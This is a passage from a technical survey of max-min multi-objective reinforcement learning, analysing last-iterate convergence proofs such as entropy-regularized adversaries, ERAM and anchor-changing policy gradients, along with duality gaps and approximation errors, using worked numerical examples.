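Whether this works depends on when the algorithm takes the positive part. The appendix takes it after averaging over the policies, when the cancellation has already happened. The positive part of a number is zero exactly when the number is zero or negative, so the same mixtures are acceptable as before, as the appendix notes. With a threshold of 1.5, the even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is still acceptable.

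The change also requires many more episodes. The original adversary samples one episode per round, but the modified one must estimate each shortfall with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, so the number of episodes per round grows in proportion to $T$ and the total grows with $T^2$. For 13,900 rounds, that means 193 million episodes instead of 13,900, before constants and logarithmic factors. The modified reward also subtracts the same estimated penalty whatever action the agent takes, so it is unclear how an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm would learn from it to help the neglected group.

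Taking the positive part for each policy before averaging solves the problem, since every policy in the mixture must then meet every threshold by itself. In the example, with deterministic policies, only $a_3$ can meet a positive threshold for both rewards, so the highest achievable threshold falls by a third, from the max-min value of 1.5 to 1. The best-response oracle also no longer works, because no weighted sum of the rewards makes $a_3$ the learner's best choice.

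In longer episodes, converting the mixture into a single policy can make returns vary much less from episode to episode. Suppose the agent faces the three-action choice again at every step, with $\gamma=0.99$. A policy drawn once per episode gives returns of $(300,0)$ or $(0,300)$. The frequency formula turns the mixture into a policy that chooses randomly between $a_1$ and $a_2$ at each step. The expected return is still 150 for each reward, but its standard deviation across episodes is only about 11. Algorithms whose final policy converges aim to reach such a policy directly, without storing a list of policies and converting it.

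## Proofs that the final policy converges

Some algorithms don't need to store a mixture of policies, because their latest policy approaches the solution. In one family of these algorithms, the learner nearly solves the current mixed-reward problem before the adversary changes the weights. In the other, both players take one small step at a time. The proofs below all cover only the tabular case, and most assume that the algorithm can compute the values of its policies exactly.

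### Why the best weights don't determine the policy

In the first family, the adversary minimizes $L(w)$, the best mixed return any policy can reach at weights $w$. This function is convex and piecewise linear because it is a maximum of scores that are linear in $w$. The slope of each piece is the return vector of the policy that is optimal there. Park and colleagues instead prove convexity by starting from the same value function for all weights and showing that the convexity inequality holds after any number of Bellman updates, and therefore in the limit.

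The lowest point of a piecewise linear function usually lies at a kink, where several policies tie. In the running example, with rewards $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$, the kink is at weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If the adversary moves downhill in gradually shrinking steps, the weights converge to this point but keep crossing it. The learner's best reply switches between $a_1$ and $a_2$ at each crossing, so the policies never converge.

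This is the indeterminacy described earlier. An algorithm could look for the right mixture by running a second optimization over the tied policies, but there can be exponentially many of them.

An entropy bonus for the policy rounds off the kinks. Let $\mathcal H(\pi)=\mathbb E[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)]$ be the discounted entropy of a policy. The adversary now minimizes

$$L_\tau(w)=\max_\pi\Big[\sum_k w_kJ_k(\pi)+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi)\Big].$$

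The learner's best reply $\pi_w$ comes from the soft Bellman equation

$$v_w(s)=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q_w(s,a)/\tau},\qquad Q_w(s,a)=\sum_k w_kr_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v_w(s'),$$

with $\pi_w(a|s)=e^{(Q_w(s,a)-v_w(s))/\tau}$. Each $w$ now has exactly one best policy, and that policy changes continuously with $w$. If the weights converge, so do the policies. Park and colleagues prove that $L_\tau$ remains convex and is also continuously differentiable. For the one-decision example it is $\tau\log(e^{3w_1/\tau}+e^{3w_2/\tau}+e^{(w_1+w_2)/\tau})$, a smooth curve in place of the kink.

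A large $\tau$ biases the policy towards randomness, while a small one leaves it very sensitive to errors in the weights. The table gives the lowest expected return of $\pi_w$ in the one-decision example, where 1.5 is the best possible.

| $\tau$ | Weights (0.50, 0.50) | Weights (0.51, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.01 |

At $\tau=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the weights is enough to ruin the policy. The last policy still converges in the limit, but the adversary has to find the weights much more precisely.

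### Estimating the slope by perturbing the weights

The 2024 algorithm of Park and colleagues descends on $L_\tau$ without knowing the transition probabilities. They had no formula for the gradient of $L_\tau$, because $Q_w$ has no closed form in $w$, so they estimated it numerically. The obvious method is to change one weight at a time and measure the difference in $L_\tau$, but this reacts badly to noise. They fit a plane through many noisy points instead. Each round goes as follows:

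1. Draw $N$ random weight vectors $w+\sigma u_n$ near the current $w$, where each $u_n$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size.
2. Copy the current Q-network $N$ times and train each copy by soft Q-learning, the sample-based version of the soft Bellman update, for its own perturbed weights.
3. Use each copy's values at the starting states to estimate $L_\tau(w+\sigma u_n)$.
4. Fit a linear regression of these estimates on the weights, and take its coefficients as the gradient.
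5. Move $w$ against the gradient, project it back onto the simplex $\Delta$, discard the copies and train the main network for the new weights.

As $N$ grows, the regression coefficients approach the gradient of a smoothed function, $\mathbb E_u[L_\tau(w+\sigma u)]$. This function is convex and differs from $L_\tau$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt K$ times a Lipschitz constant of $L_\tau$, so a small $\sigma$ introduces little bias.

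The practical version departs from this theory in two ways. The first is the number of copies, $N$, which had to be around 20 in the traffic-light tests of Park and colleagues. With 16 rewards, the regression has 17 coefficients, so 20 points leave very little to average out the noise.

The second problem seems more serious. The theory requires the optimal soft value at each perturbed weight vector, but the implementation gives each copy a single gradient step. If all the copies share one target network, as the pseudocode suggests, the perturbed weights affect that step only through the immediate reward, so the estimated slope leaves out their effect on later rewards. No convergence theorem covers this version. Byeon and colleagues attribute only average-iterate convergence to the method.

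### The slope is the return vector

It turns out that the gradient has a very simple form. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, prove that

$$\frac{\partial L_\tau(w)}{\partial w_k}=J_k(\pi_w).$$

The reason is that a small increase in $w_k$ raises the score of any fixed policy at the rate $J_k$. The best policy also changes a little, but because it already maximized the score, this change has no first-order effect on it. The same holds in the one-decision example, where differentiating $\tau\log(e^{3w_1/\tau}+e^{3w_2/\tau}+e^{(w_1+w_2)/\tau})$ with respect to $w_1$ gives $3p_1+p_3$, the expected first return under the softmax probabilities. So the 20 copies were estimating something the algorithm could have found by running its current policy.

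The formula also shows why minimizing $L_\tau$ solves the max-min problem. At the minimum, the adversary can't lower $L_\tau$ by shifting weight from a higher return to a lower one, so all the weight is on the rewards with the lowest return, as a saddle point requires.

The 2026 algorithm repeats soft value iteration until the Q-table barely changes, computes the return vector of the resulting policy, and takes the step

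$$w_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_\Delta\big(w_t-\lambda\,(J_1(\pi_t),\dots,J_K(\pi_t))\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_\Delta$ picks the nearest point in the simplex. Subtracting returns takes the least from the worst reward, so its weight rises relative to the others.

It also handles constraints, such as a limit on a traffic system's emissions. A constraint $J_i(\pi)\ge b_i$ gets a multiplier $u_i\ge0$, which adds $u_i(J_i(\pi)-b_i)$ to the learner's score. The gradient in $u_i$ is $J_i(\pi)-b_i$, so the same kind of step works, except that it clips $u_i$ at zero instead of projecting onto the simplex. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies all the constraints with strict inequality, because otherwise the multipliers might grow without limit.

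### How large a step is safe

A gradient step can overshoot if the gradient changes quickly. The safe step size therefore depends on the curvature of $L_\tau$, which Park and colleagues also derive:

$$\nabla^2L_\tau(w)=\frac1\tau\sum_s d(s)\ \mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_w}\big(Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_K(s,a)\big).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to state $s$, and $Q_k(s,a)$ is the return under reward $k$, without the entropy bonus, after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi_w$. The curvature is large when the policy randomizes between actions with very different returns. Covariance matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so the formula proves convexity again.

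If $r_k^{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of reward $k$, each $Q_k$ is at most $r_k^{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, and the visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The curvature therefore never exceeds

$$M=\frac{1}{\tau(1-\gamma)}\sum_k\Big(\frac{r_k^{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big)^2,$$

with one more term in the sum for each constraint. The theorem uses the step size $\lambda=1/M$.

With $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.1$ and two rewards between 0 and 1, the first factor is 100 and the sum is 200, so $M=20{,}000$ and the step size is 0.00005. The two returns can differ by at most 10, so each step moves a weight by at most 0.00025. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore takes at least 1,200 steps, and each step requires solving an MDP. With $\gamma=0.99$, it takes at least 120,000 steps.

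Reducing the entropy bias makes the steps even smaller. Park and colleagues bound the bias by $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.1 for three actions, when returns are at most 10. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires $\tau\approx0.009$, which raises $M$ to about 220,000.

But $M$ is a worst case, and real problems can allow much larger steps. Suppose the agent faces the three-action choice forever, with the rewards divided by 3 to give $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. Its choices don't affect later states, so the action values differ only by the immediate reward and the true curvature is at most 50. A step of 0.02, which is 400 times the one in the theorem, would be safe.

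### The geometric rate

With steps of $1/M$, the 2026 theorem gives

$$\|w_t-w^*\|\le\Big(1-\frac mM\Big)^t\|w_0-w^*\|+\frac{B\,\delta}{m},$$

where $m$ is the smallest curvature in any direction over all the weights the algorithm might visit, $\delta$ is the largest error in the Q-table when the inner loop stops, and $B$ depends on the reward bounds, the number of states and $\gamma$. The first term shrinks by a constant factor per step. The second stays, and it disappears only if the inner loop finds the exact solution.

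The theorem requires $m$ to be positive, and its spanning assumption ensures this. The assumption is that, at some state the policy visits, the vectors $(Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_K(s,a))$, one for each action, span all $K$ dimensions after their average under the policy is subtracted. With constraints, the vectors must span more dimensions. Otherwise the covariance matrix at that state is singular.

The assumption can fail in ordinary cases, although Park and colleagues say it fails only in degenerate ones. The centred vectors have a weighted average of zero, so the vectors for $|A|$ actions span at most $|A|-1$ dimensions. The assumption therefore requires more actions than rewards, and a traffic light with four phases and one reward for each of four roads can't satisfy it.

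But the assumption is also stronger than necessary in unconstrained problems. Weights that sum to one can't all rise together, so curvature in the remaining $K-1$ directions is enough. For example, when the only actions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the assumption fails but the weights still converge geometrically.

The guaranteed rate can also be very slow. In the repeated three-action problem, the curvature is smallest when all the weight is on one reward. The policy then picks that reward's best action 99.9% of the time, so the covariance is close to zero. The smallest curvature is about 0.0008, and the guaranteed factor per step is no better than $1-4\times10^{-8}$. At that rate, halving the error takes 17 million steps. Near the solution, however, the curvature in the direction the weights can move is about 46, and the same algorithm halves its error about every 300 steps.

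The small $m$ also enlarges the second term, to about $330{,}000\,\delta$ for this problem, so keeping the weights within 0.01 requires a Q-table that is accurate to $3\times10^{-8}$. A table can reach this accuracy in fewer than 200 sweeps of soft value iteration, because each sweep multiplies the error by at most 0.9, but a learned value function would never be that accurate.

Park and colleagues also analyze the case without the spanning assumption. In that case, a standard result for smooth convex functions still guarantees that $L_\tau(w_T)$ is within $M\|w_0-w^*\|^2/(2T)$ of its minimum after $T$ exact steps. Since the gradient is the return vector, smoothness then implies that the last policy's return vector is within $M\|w_0-w^*\|/\sqrt T$ of the solution's. So the final policy's returns converge with or without the assumption, which only affects the speed.

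### Moving the policy and the weights together

After a small change in the weights, the old policy is still nearly optimal, so solving the new MDP from scratch wastes computation. ERAM (Entropy-Regularized Adversary for Max-min MORL), the main algorithm of Byeon and colleagues, therefore makes one policy update and one weight update per round. It is designed to find a saddle point of the game in which both players receive an entropy bonus, with coefficient $\tau$ for the learner and $\tau_w$ for the adversary.

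**The learner's update.** Without entropy, the natural policy gradient for a softmax policy multiplies $\pi_t(a|s)$ by $\exp(\tfrac{\eta}{1-\gamma}Q(s,a))$ and normalizes. The entropy bonus changes the value of an action from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)-\tau\log\pi_t(a|s)$, since choosing an unlikely action earns a larger bonus. Substituting this and collecting the powers of $\pi_t$ gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a|s)^{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{\varepsilon\,Q(s,a)/\tau},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\eta\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

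Here $Q$ is the soft value of the current policy for the current weights. The formula moves the log-probabilities a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards $Q/\tau$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the learner would switch directly to the Boltzmann policy for its current value estimates.

**The adversary's update.** The adversary takes a mirror descent step but keeps its entropy bonus exact instead of linearizing it:

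$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\Big\{\lambda\sum_kw_kJ_k(\pi_t)-\lambda\tau_wH(w)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,w_t)\Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_k$ to a constant, which accounts for the weights summing to one, gives $(1+\lambda\tau_w)\log w_k=\log w_{t,k}-\lambda J_k(\pi_t)+\text{const}$. Hence

$$w_{t+1,k}\ \propto\ w_{t,k}^{\,1-\kappa}\,e^{-\kappa J_k(\pi_t)/\tau_w},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda\tau_w}{1+\lambda\tau_w}.$$

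This has the same form as the learner's update, with a fraction $\kappa$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Using the exact entropy keeps $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for any positive $\lambda$ and $\tau_w$. Linearizing the entropy would give $\kappa=\lambda\tau_w$, which exceeds 1 if the step is too large.

For example, let the returns be $(3,1)$, $\tau_w=1$ and $\lambda=1$, so that $\kappa=\tfrac12$. After one step, equal weights become proportional to $(e^{-1.5},e^{-0.5})$, which is about $(0.27,0.73)$. If the returns stayed the same, the next step would give $(0.18,0.82)$, and the weights would converge to $(0.12,0.88)$. Without the entropy bonus, they would converge to $(0,1)$.

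### The last-iterate theorem

Byeon and colleagues prove that, with exact policy evaluation and a large enough $\tau_w$, the latest policy and weights converge to the saddle point of the regularized game from any starting point:

$$\|\log\pi^*-\log\pi_t\|_\infty\le C_1\rho^t,\qquad \|w^*-w_t\|_\infty\le C_2\rho^t,\qquad \rho\le1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

The step sizes are

$$\eta=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{\tau},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau_w(1-\varepsilon^2)},$$

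so $\eta$ is of order $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ of order $\varepsilon^2$. In the notation of the updates, this means $\kappa=\varepsilon^2$. The adversary has to be slower so that the learner can keep up with the weights. The exponent 2 isn't special, and the paper notes that any power above 1 would do.

The proof holds for any $\varepsilon<48(1-\gamma)/121$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this limit is about 0.04, so in each round the learner moves up to 4% of the way to its target and the adversary up to 0.16%. At these limits, the error bound shrinks tenfold about every 2,900 rounds. Each round only requires evaluating the current policy, whereas a weight step in the first family requires finding an optimal one. If the values are estimates, the error bound gains a term proportional to their error divided by $\varepsilon^2$, which the paper uses to bound the number of samples.

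General results on games don't cover this case, because returns are not concave in the policy parameters. The proof instead follows the errors of both players from round to round. Write $e_\pi$ for the policy's error and $e_w$ for the error in the weights, in suitable units. Leaving out a third quantity that the full proof also tracks, the recursion is

$$e_\pi'\le\big(1-\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)e_\pi+\varepsilon\,\frac{2KQ_{\max}}{\tau_w}\,e_w,\qquad e_w'\le(1-\varepsilon^2)\,e_w+\varepsilon^2\,\frac C\tau\,e_\pi.$$

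$Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible soft value of a single reward, and $C$ bounds how strongly the returns react to a change in the policy. Each player's own error shrinks, but it also picks up some of the other's. Both errors vanish only if this feedback is weak enough, which here means

$$\frac{2KCQ_{\max}}{\tau\,\tau_w}<1-\gamma.$$

A large $\tau_w$ achieves this by making the adversary respond less to the returns.

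### The condition on the adversary's entropy

The proof requires the left-hand side to be at most $(1-\gamma)/3$. Inserting the bounds on $C$ and $Q_{\max}$ turns this into the condition stated in the theorem:

$$\tau_w\ \ge\ \frac{12K\,(r_{\max}+\tau\log|A|)^2}{\tau(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. This is an enormous amount of regularization. A small $\tau$ makes the right-hand side large because of the division by $\tau$, and a large $\tau$ does so because of the square. The best choice is $\tau=r_{\max}/\log|A|$, and it still leaves

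$$\tau_w\ \ge\ \frac{48K\,r_{\max}\log|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

For two rewards between $-1$ and 1, three actions and $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau_w$ must be at least 1.05 million, but two returns can differ by at most 20.

At the saddle point the weights are proportional to $e^{-J_k/\tau_w}$, so such a large $\tau_w$ makes them almost equal. Returns differ by at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing this by the smallest allowed $\tau_w$ shows that the logarithms of any two weights differ by at most

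$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{24K\log|A|}.$$

The size of the rewards cancels out. With at least two rewards and two actions, this is at most 0.03, even at $\gamma=0$. So in every problem the theorem covers, the final weights are within about 3% of each other, and within 0.003% at $\gamma=0.9$.

A large $\tau_w$ defeats the purpose of having an adversary. When the adversary best-responds, its part of the payoff is $-\tau_w\log\sum_ke^{-J_k/\tau_w}$. This is close to the minimum of the returns for small $\tau_w$, but for large $\tau_w$ it is close to their average, apart from a constant. For large $\tau_w$, the theorem therefore proves convergence to a policy that essentially maximizes the average reward, with some entropy.

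Consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between rewards of $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$. The max-min policy takes the first action a third of the time, and both returns are 3.33. The theorem requires $\tau_w$ to be at least 2.7 million. At that value, the saddle point has nearly equal weights, the policy takes the first action 92% of the time, and the second return is only 0.38. With $\tau_w=0.05$, the saddle point's lower return would be 3.32, but the theorem doesn't cover that value.

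Byeon and colleagues remark that the regularized solution is close to the original one if both coefficients are small, because the difference in value grows at most linearly with them. This is correct, but the theorem doesn't cover small coefficients. The adversary's entropy can reach $\log K$, so it contributes up to $\tau_w\log K$ to the error bound. At the smallest $\tau_w$ that the theorem allows, this contribution is at least 23 times the largest possible difference between two returns, so the bound is useless.

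A useful guarantee would need a different argument, because tightening this proof does not relax the condition enough. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the appendix uses it only to keep the feedback below $(1-\gamma)/3$. Requiring only that the feedback stay below $1-\gamma$, and using the exact expression for $C$ instead of a simpler upper bound, reduces the factor of 48 to about 6.7 at $\gamma=0.9$. For two rewards and two actions, $\tau_w$ must then still exceed about 93,000.

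There are signs that one exists. The paper's tabular simulations use $\tau_w=0.05$, far below the roughly 30 billion that the condition would require for the smallest problems, and the Nash gap still falls quickly. Byeon and colleagues discuss a theorem by Cen and colleagues about zero-sum Markov games, in which both players choose actions in every state. They conclude that its proof also works for max-min problems if the two players use equal step sizes and equal entropy coefficients, after rescaling the adversary's entropy by $1/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem requires no minimum entropy coefficient, but it covers a different algorithm, which adds a correction to each player's step. So the need for a large $\tau_w$ is probably a weakness of this proof, though nobody seems to have shown that for ERAM itself.

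### An adaptive variant without a proof

ERAM's entropy bonus pulls the weights towards equality, since $H(w)$ is $\log K$ minus the KL divergence of $w$ from the uniform distribution. The same paper proposes a variant, ARAM (Adaptively Regularized Adversary for Max-min MORL), that pulls them towards a changing reference vector $c$ instead:

$$w_{t+1,k}\ \propto\ w_{t,k}^{\,1-\kappa}\,c_k^{\,\kappa}\,e^{-\kappa J_k(\pi_t)/\tau_w},\qquad c_k\ \propto\ \exp\big(\mathbb E[r_k(s,a)\,r_j(s,a)]\big),$$

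where $j$ is the reward with the lowest return in the previous batch. The idea is to emphasize the worst reward together with others that tend to rise and fall with it. Byeon and colleagues leave the theory of ARAM to future work.

The running example shows why a proof would be difficult. Under the even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$, the product of the two rewards is always zero, while the average square of either one is 4.5. The reference $c$ is about $(0.01,0.99)$ if the second return is slightly lower and $(0.99,0.01)$ if the first is. The returns are equal at the max-min policy, so even a tiny fluctuation there can make $c$ jump between these values. Small values of $\kappa$ would average out many of these jumps, but the analysis of ERAM relies on a fixed target.

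The reference can also fail to help a reward that the policy neglects completely. If the learner always plays $a_1$, the second reward is always zero, so both products are zero, $c$ is uniform, and ARAM makes the same update as ERAM. The problem doesn't arise when rewards are negative waiting times, because the road with the longest waits tends to have the largest products.

### Regularizing towards a moving policy

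*Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to regularize without a permanent bias. The method penalizes the KL divergence from an anchor policy, takes natural policy gradient steps until it has nearly solved the penalized problem, and then makes the result the new anchor. The penalty disappears once the anchor stops moving, whereas an entropy bonus pulls towards the uniform policy even at the solution.

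In the running example with even weights and a penalty coefficient of 1, each change of anchor multiplies the action probabilities by $e^{Q(a)}$, where $Q$ is 1.5 for $a_1$ and $a_2$ and 1 for $a_3$. Starting from the uniform policy, the factors after ten changes are $e^{15}$ and $e^{10}$, so the policy is the same as if the agent had solved the problem once with an entropy coefficient of 0.1. The lowest return is then 1.498, and it approaches 1.5 with further changes. This calculation holds the weights fixed, but in the max-min problem the adversary also changes them.

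The framework can combine this inner procedure with different first-order methods for the outer problem. The paper covers max-min, constrained MDPs, and smooth concave functions of the returns. For softmax policies with exact gradients, it proves convergence at a rate of $1/T$ up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of iterations, without further assumptions about the MDP. The averaging proofs in the previous section only give a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ and require a nearly optimal policy in each round.

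The anchor method's $1/T$ rate is slower than ERAM's geometric rate, but ERAM approaches the solution of a regularized game, which under the theorem's condition is far from the max-min problem. The anchor method addresses the original problem and requires no spanning assumption or minimum entropy coefficient. However, a $1/T$ rate alone does not imply that the last policy converges, because optimization methods often achieve such rates only for an average of their iterates.

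## What the proofs lose when policies and values are approximated

The tabular proofs rely on three conditions that can fail under approximation: the learner can use any randomized policy, its updates use accurate action values, and following gradients leads it to a best reply. Each failure affects the guarantee differently, and some matter much more for max-min problems than for problems with one reward.

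### Restricted policy classes can have a duality gap

Suppose the learner in the running example, with rewards $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$, may only use deterministic policies. The max-min value is then 1, which the learner gets by always playing $a_3$. The min-max value is still 1.5, because the learner has a deterministic best reply to any weights. The duality gap is therefore 0.5.

For any policy class, the min-max value equals the highest minimum return that a mixture can achieve, where a mixture draws one policy from the class for each episode. This follows from the minimax theorem, because the return vectors of such mixtures form a convex set. The gap between the min-max value and the max-min value over single policies is therefore what the learner would gain by using a mixture. The gap doesn't affect algorithms that output a mixture, but an algorithm that outputs a single network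 can fall short of the min-max value by the full gap.

Classes of randomized policies can also have a gap between the max-min and min-max values. If the three actions have a single feature with values $1$, $-1$ and $0$, a softmax policy with parameter $\theta$ plays them with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$. The max-min value is $4/3$, attained at $\theta=0$. The min-max value is still 1.5, because policies with very large positive or negative $\theta$ almost always play $a_1$ or $a_2$. A class with a gap has no saddle point for the final policy and weights to converge to.

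The Gaussian policies common in continuous control have the same problem. Suppose an action is a real number. Actions between 1 and 1.2 give rewards of $(3,0)$, actions between $-1.2$ and $-1$ give $(0,3)$, actions within 0.1 of zero give $(1,1)$, and all others give $(0,0)$. A policy with two equal peaks, one in each outer interval, can achieve a lowest return of 1.5, but a Gaussian has only one peak, and its lowest return never exceeds 1.

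### How much a rich class can lose

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) studies the related problem of maximizing $J_0(\pi)$ subject to $J_i(\pi)\ge b_i$. It proves that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded, the learner may use any policy, and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly (Slater's condition). The proof considers policies that are optimal for two different sets of thresholds. Averaging their state-action frequencies gives a policy that meets the average thresholds with the average return. The optimal value is therefore concave in the thresholds, which together with Slater's condition implies a zero gap.

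The same argument works for max-min problems, including those with continuous states and actions, which the earlier proof for finite tables didn't cover. Slater's condition always holds here because the floor $c$ in the constraints $J_k(\pi)\ge c$ is a free variable, so lowering it makes every constraint strict.

For restricted classes, Paternain and colleagues call a parametrization $\varepsilon$-universal if, for every policy $\pi$, it contains some $\pi_\theta$ with $\sum_a|\pi(a|s)-\pi_\theta(a|s)|\le\varepsilon$ in every state. To see what this costs, consider the performance difference lemma, a standard identity for two policies:

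$$J_k(\pi)-J_k(\pi')=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\big)\,Q_k^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$ under $\pi$. The visits sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$ the action values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Replacing $\pi$ by its nearest member of the class therefore changes each return by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

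Paternain and colleagues' theorem has $1-\gamma$ in the denominator instead of $(1-\gamma)^2$, which seems correct only for returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action, which ends all rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a perfect policy has a return of 100. If the policy class can't give any action a probability above 0.999, then $\varepsilon=0.002$ and the best return is 90.9, a loss of 9.1. The printed formula bounds this loss by 0.2, while the formula above bounds it by 10.

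In a max-min problem, the restricted max-min value is at most this amount below the unrestricted one. The restricted min-max value lies between them, so the gap between the two restricted values is also at most this amount. The bound for constrained problems multiplies the error by the size of the optimal multipliers, which can be very large if the constraints are barely feasible. The max-min bound avoids this factor because max-min weights always sum to one. The policy class only has to contain one policy close to a max-min policy, rather than approximate every policy. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 when rewards are between 0 and 1, that policy has to match the max-min policy to within $\varepsilon=0.002$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and to within 0.00002 at $\gamma=0.99$.

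Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that policy networks are often not universal, since many output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. They also tested coarser policy classes in a grid world by forcing groups of neighbouring cells to share one action distribution. The agent had to reach a goal while crossing an unsafe bridge in at most 1% of cases. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent couldn't learn to reach the goal.

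Their convergence theorem for multiplier updates assumes that, for any multipliers, a reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a policy whose mixed return is within a fixed distance of the best. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, make the same assumption for agents that must stay in a safe region. Both theorems show that the *dual value* comes close to the optimal value, but the latest policy may still be poor because of the indeterminacy described earlier.

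### Natural policy gradient with linear features

A log-linear policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a|s)\propto e^{\phi(s,a)^\top\theta}$, with a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ for each state and action. The gradient of its log-probability is

$$\bar\phi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'|s)\,\phi(s,a').$$

These centred features are called compatible features because they turn the natural gradient into a regression problem. Instead of inverting the Fisher matrix, the learner can find the coefficients $g_t$ for which $\bar\phi(s,a)^\top g_t$ best fits the advantages, that is, the action values minus their average under the policy. It then adds a multiple $\alpha$ of $g_t$ to $\theta_t$, which gives

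$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a|s)\,e^{\alpha\,\phi(s,a)^\top g_t}.$$

This is the tabular update with the fitted value $\hat Q_t=\phi^\top g_t$ in place of the true value $Q_t$. The fit only has to get the differences between action values in each state right, because adding the same number to all the action values in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

The performance difference lemma shows what fitting errors cost. Let $\pi^*$ be any policy that the learner competes with, and $d^*$ its visits. In round $t$ the learner's shortfall is

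$$\sum_k w_{t,k}\big(J_k(\pi^*)-J_k(\pi_t)\big)=\sum_s d^*(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a|s)-\pi_t(a|s)\big)\big(\hat Q_t+(Q_t-\hat Q_t)\big)(s,a).$$

The part with $\hat Q_t$ shrinks with more rounds. In each state, the policy update is the Hedge algorithm over actions, with $\hat Q_t$ as the payoffs. If these payoffs span a range of at most $R$ and the learner starts from the uniform policy, the earlier regret bound limits the average of this part over $T$ rounds to

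$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|A|}{2T}}.$$

The fitting error $Q_t-\hat Q_t$ doesn't shrink with more rounds. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ be the mean squared error over the states that $\pi^*$ visits, with actions drawn uniformly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this part is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{|A|\,\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of this form for a single reward. The bound separates the error that more data would remove from the bias that remains even with the best coefficients.

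In the one-feature example, at even weights and $\theta=0$, the action values are $(1.5,1.5,1)$. The feature has values $(1,-1,0)$, so no multiple of it ranks both $a_1$ and $a_2$ above $a_3$. The best fit is $g=0$, which leaves the policy uniform with a return of $4/3$. This return is $1/6$ below the highest action value, $1.5$, and the fitting error accounts for all of that gap.

#### Errors where the policy doesn't go

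The bound depends on errors at the states that $\pi^*$ visits, but the learner collects its data with $\pi_t$. If $\pi^*$ visits some state $C$ times as often as that state appears in the training data, the mean squared error can be up to $C$ times as large under $\pi^*$ as in training.

With four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, keeping the error term below 0.1 requires a root-mean-square error of 0.0025, for values that can be as large as 10. If $C=1{,}000$, the error on the training data has to be about 0.00008. This problem is worse in a max-min game than with a single reward, because the learner may spend a long time on one reward and visit few of the states that matter for another. When the weights shift, it has to act on value estimates based on very little data.

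The adversary doesn't have this problem if it estimates returns by running the current policy, since it uses only that policy's $K$ average returns. Mixing rewards doesn't add a new source of error either. For a fixed policy, $Q_w^\pi=\sum_kw_kQ_k^\pi$, so features that represent the values of each reward also represent the values of every mixture.

### From constraint multipliers to weights on a simplex

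Ding, Zhang and colleagues combined natural policy gradient with multiplier updates in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Each round updates the policy with one natural gradient step on the reward plus the weighted constraint terms, and the multiplier with one projected gradient step. Averaged over $T$ rounds, the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation both shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. With log-linear policies, they shrink at the same rate, but only down to an error floor that depends on the quality of the features.

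The policy step carries over to max-min problems unchanged. Hedge's regret bound holds for any sequence of payoffs, so the weights may change in every round. The max-min proof does not need Slater's condition, which the constrained proof uses to bound the multipliers, because weights on a simplex are always bounded. It also does not need the extra argument that turns a bound on the Lagrangian into a bound on constraint violation, since minimizing over the weights gives the lowest return directly.

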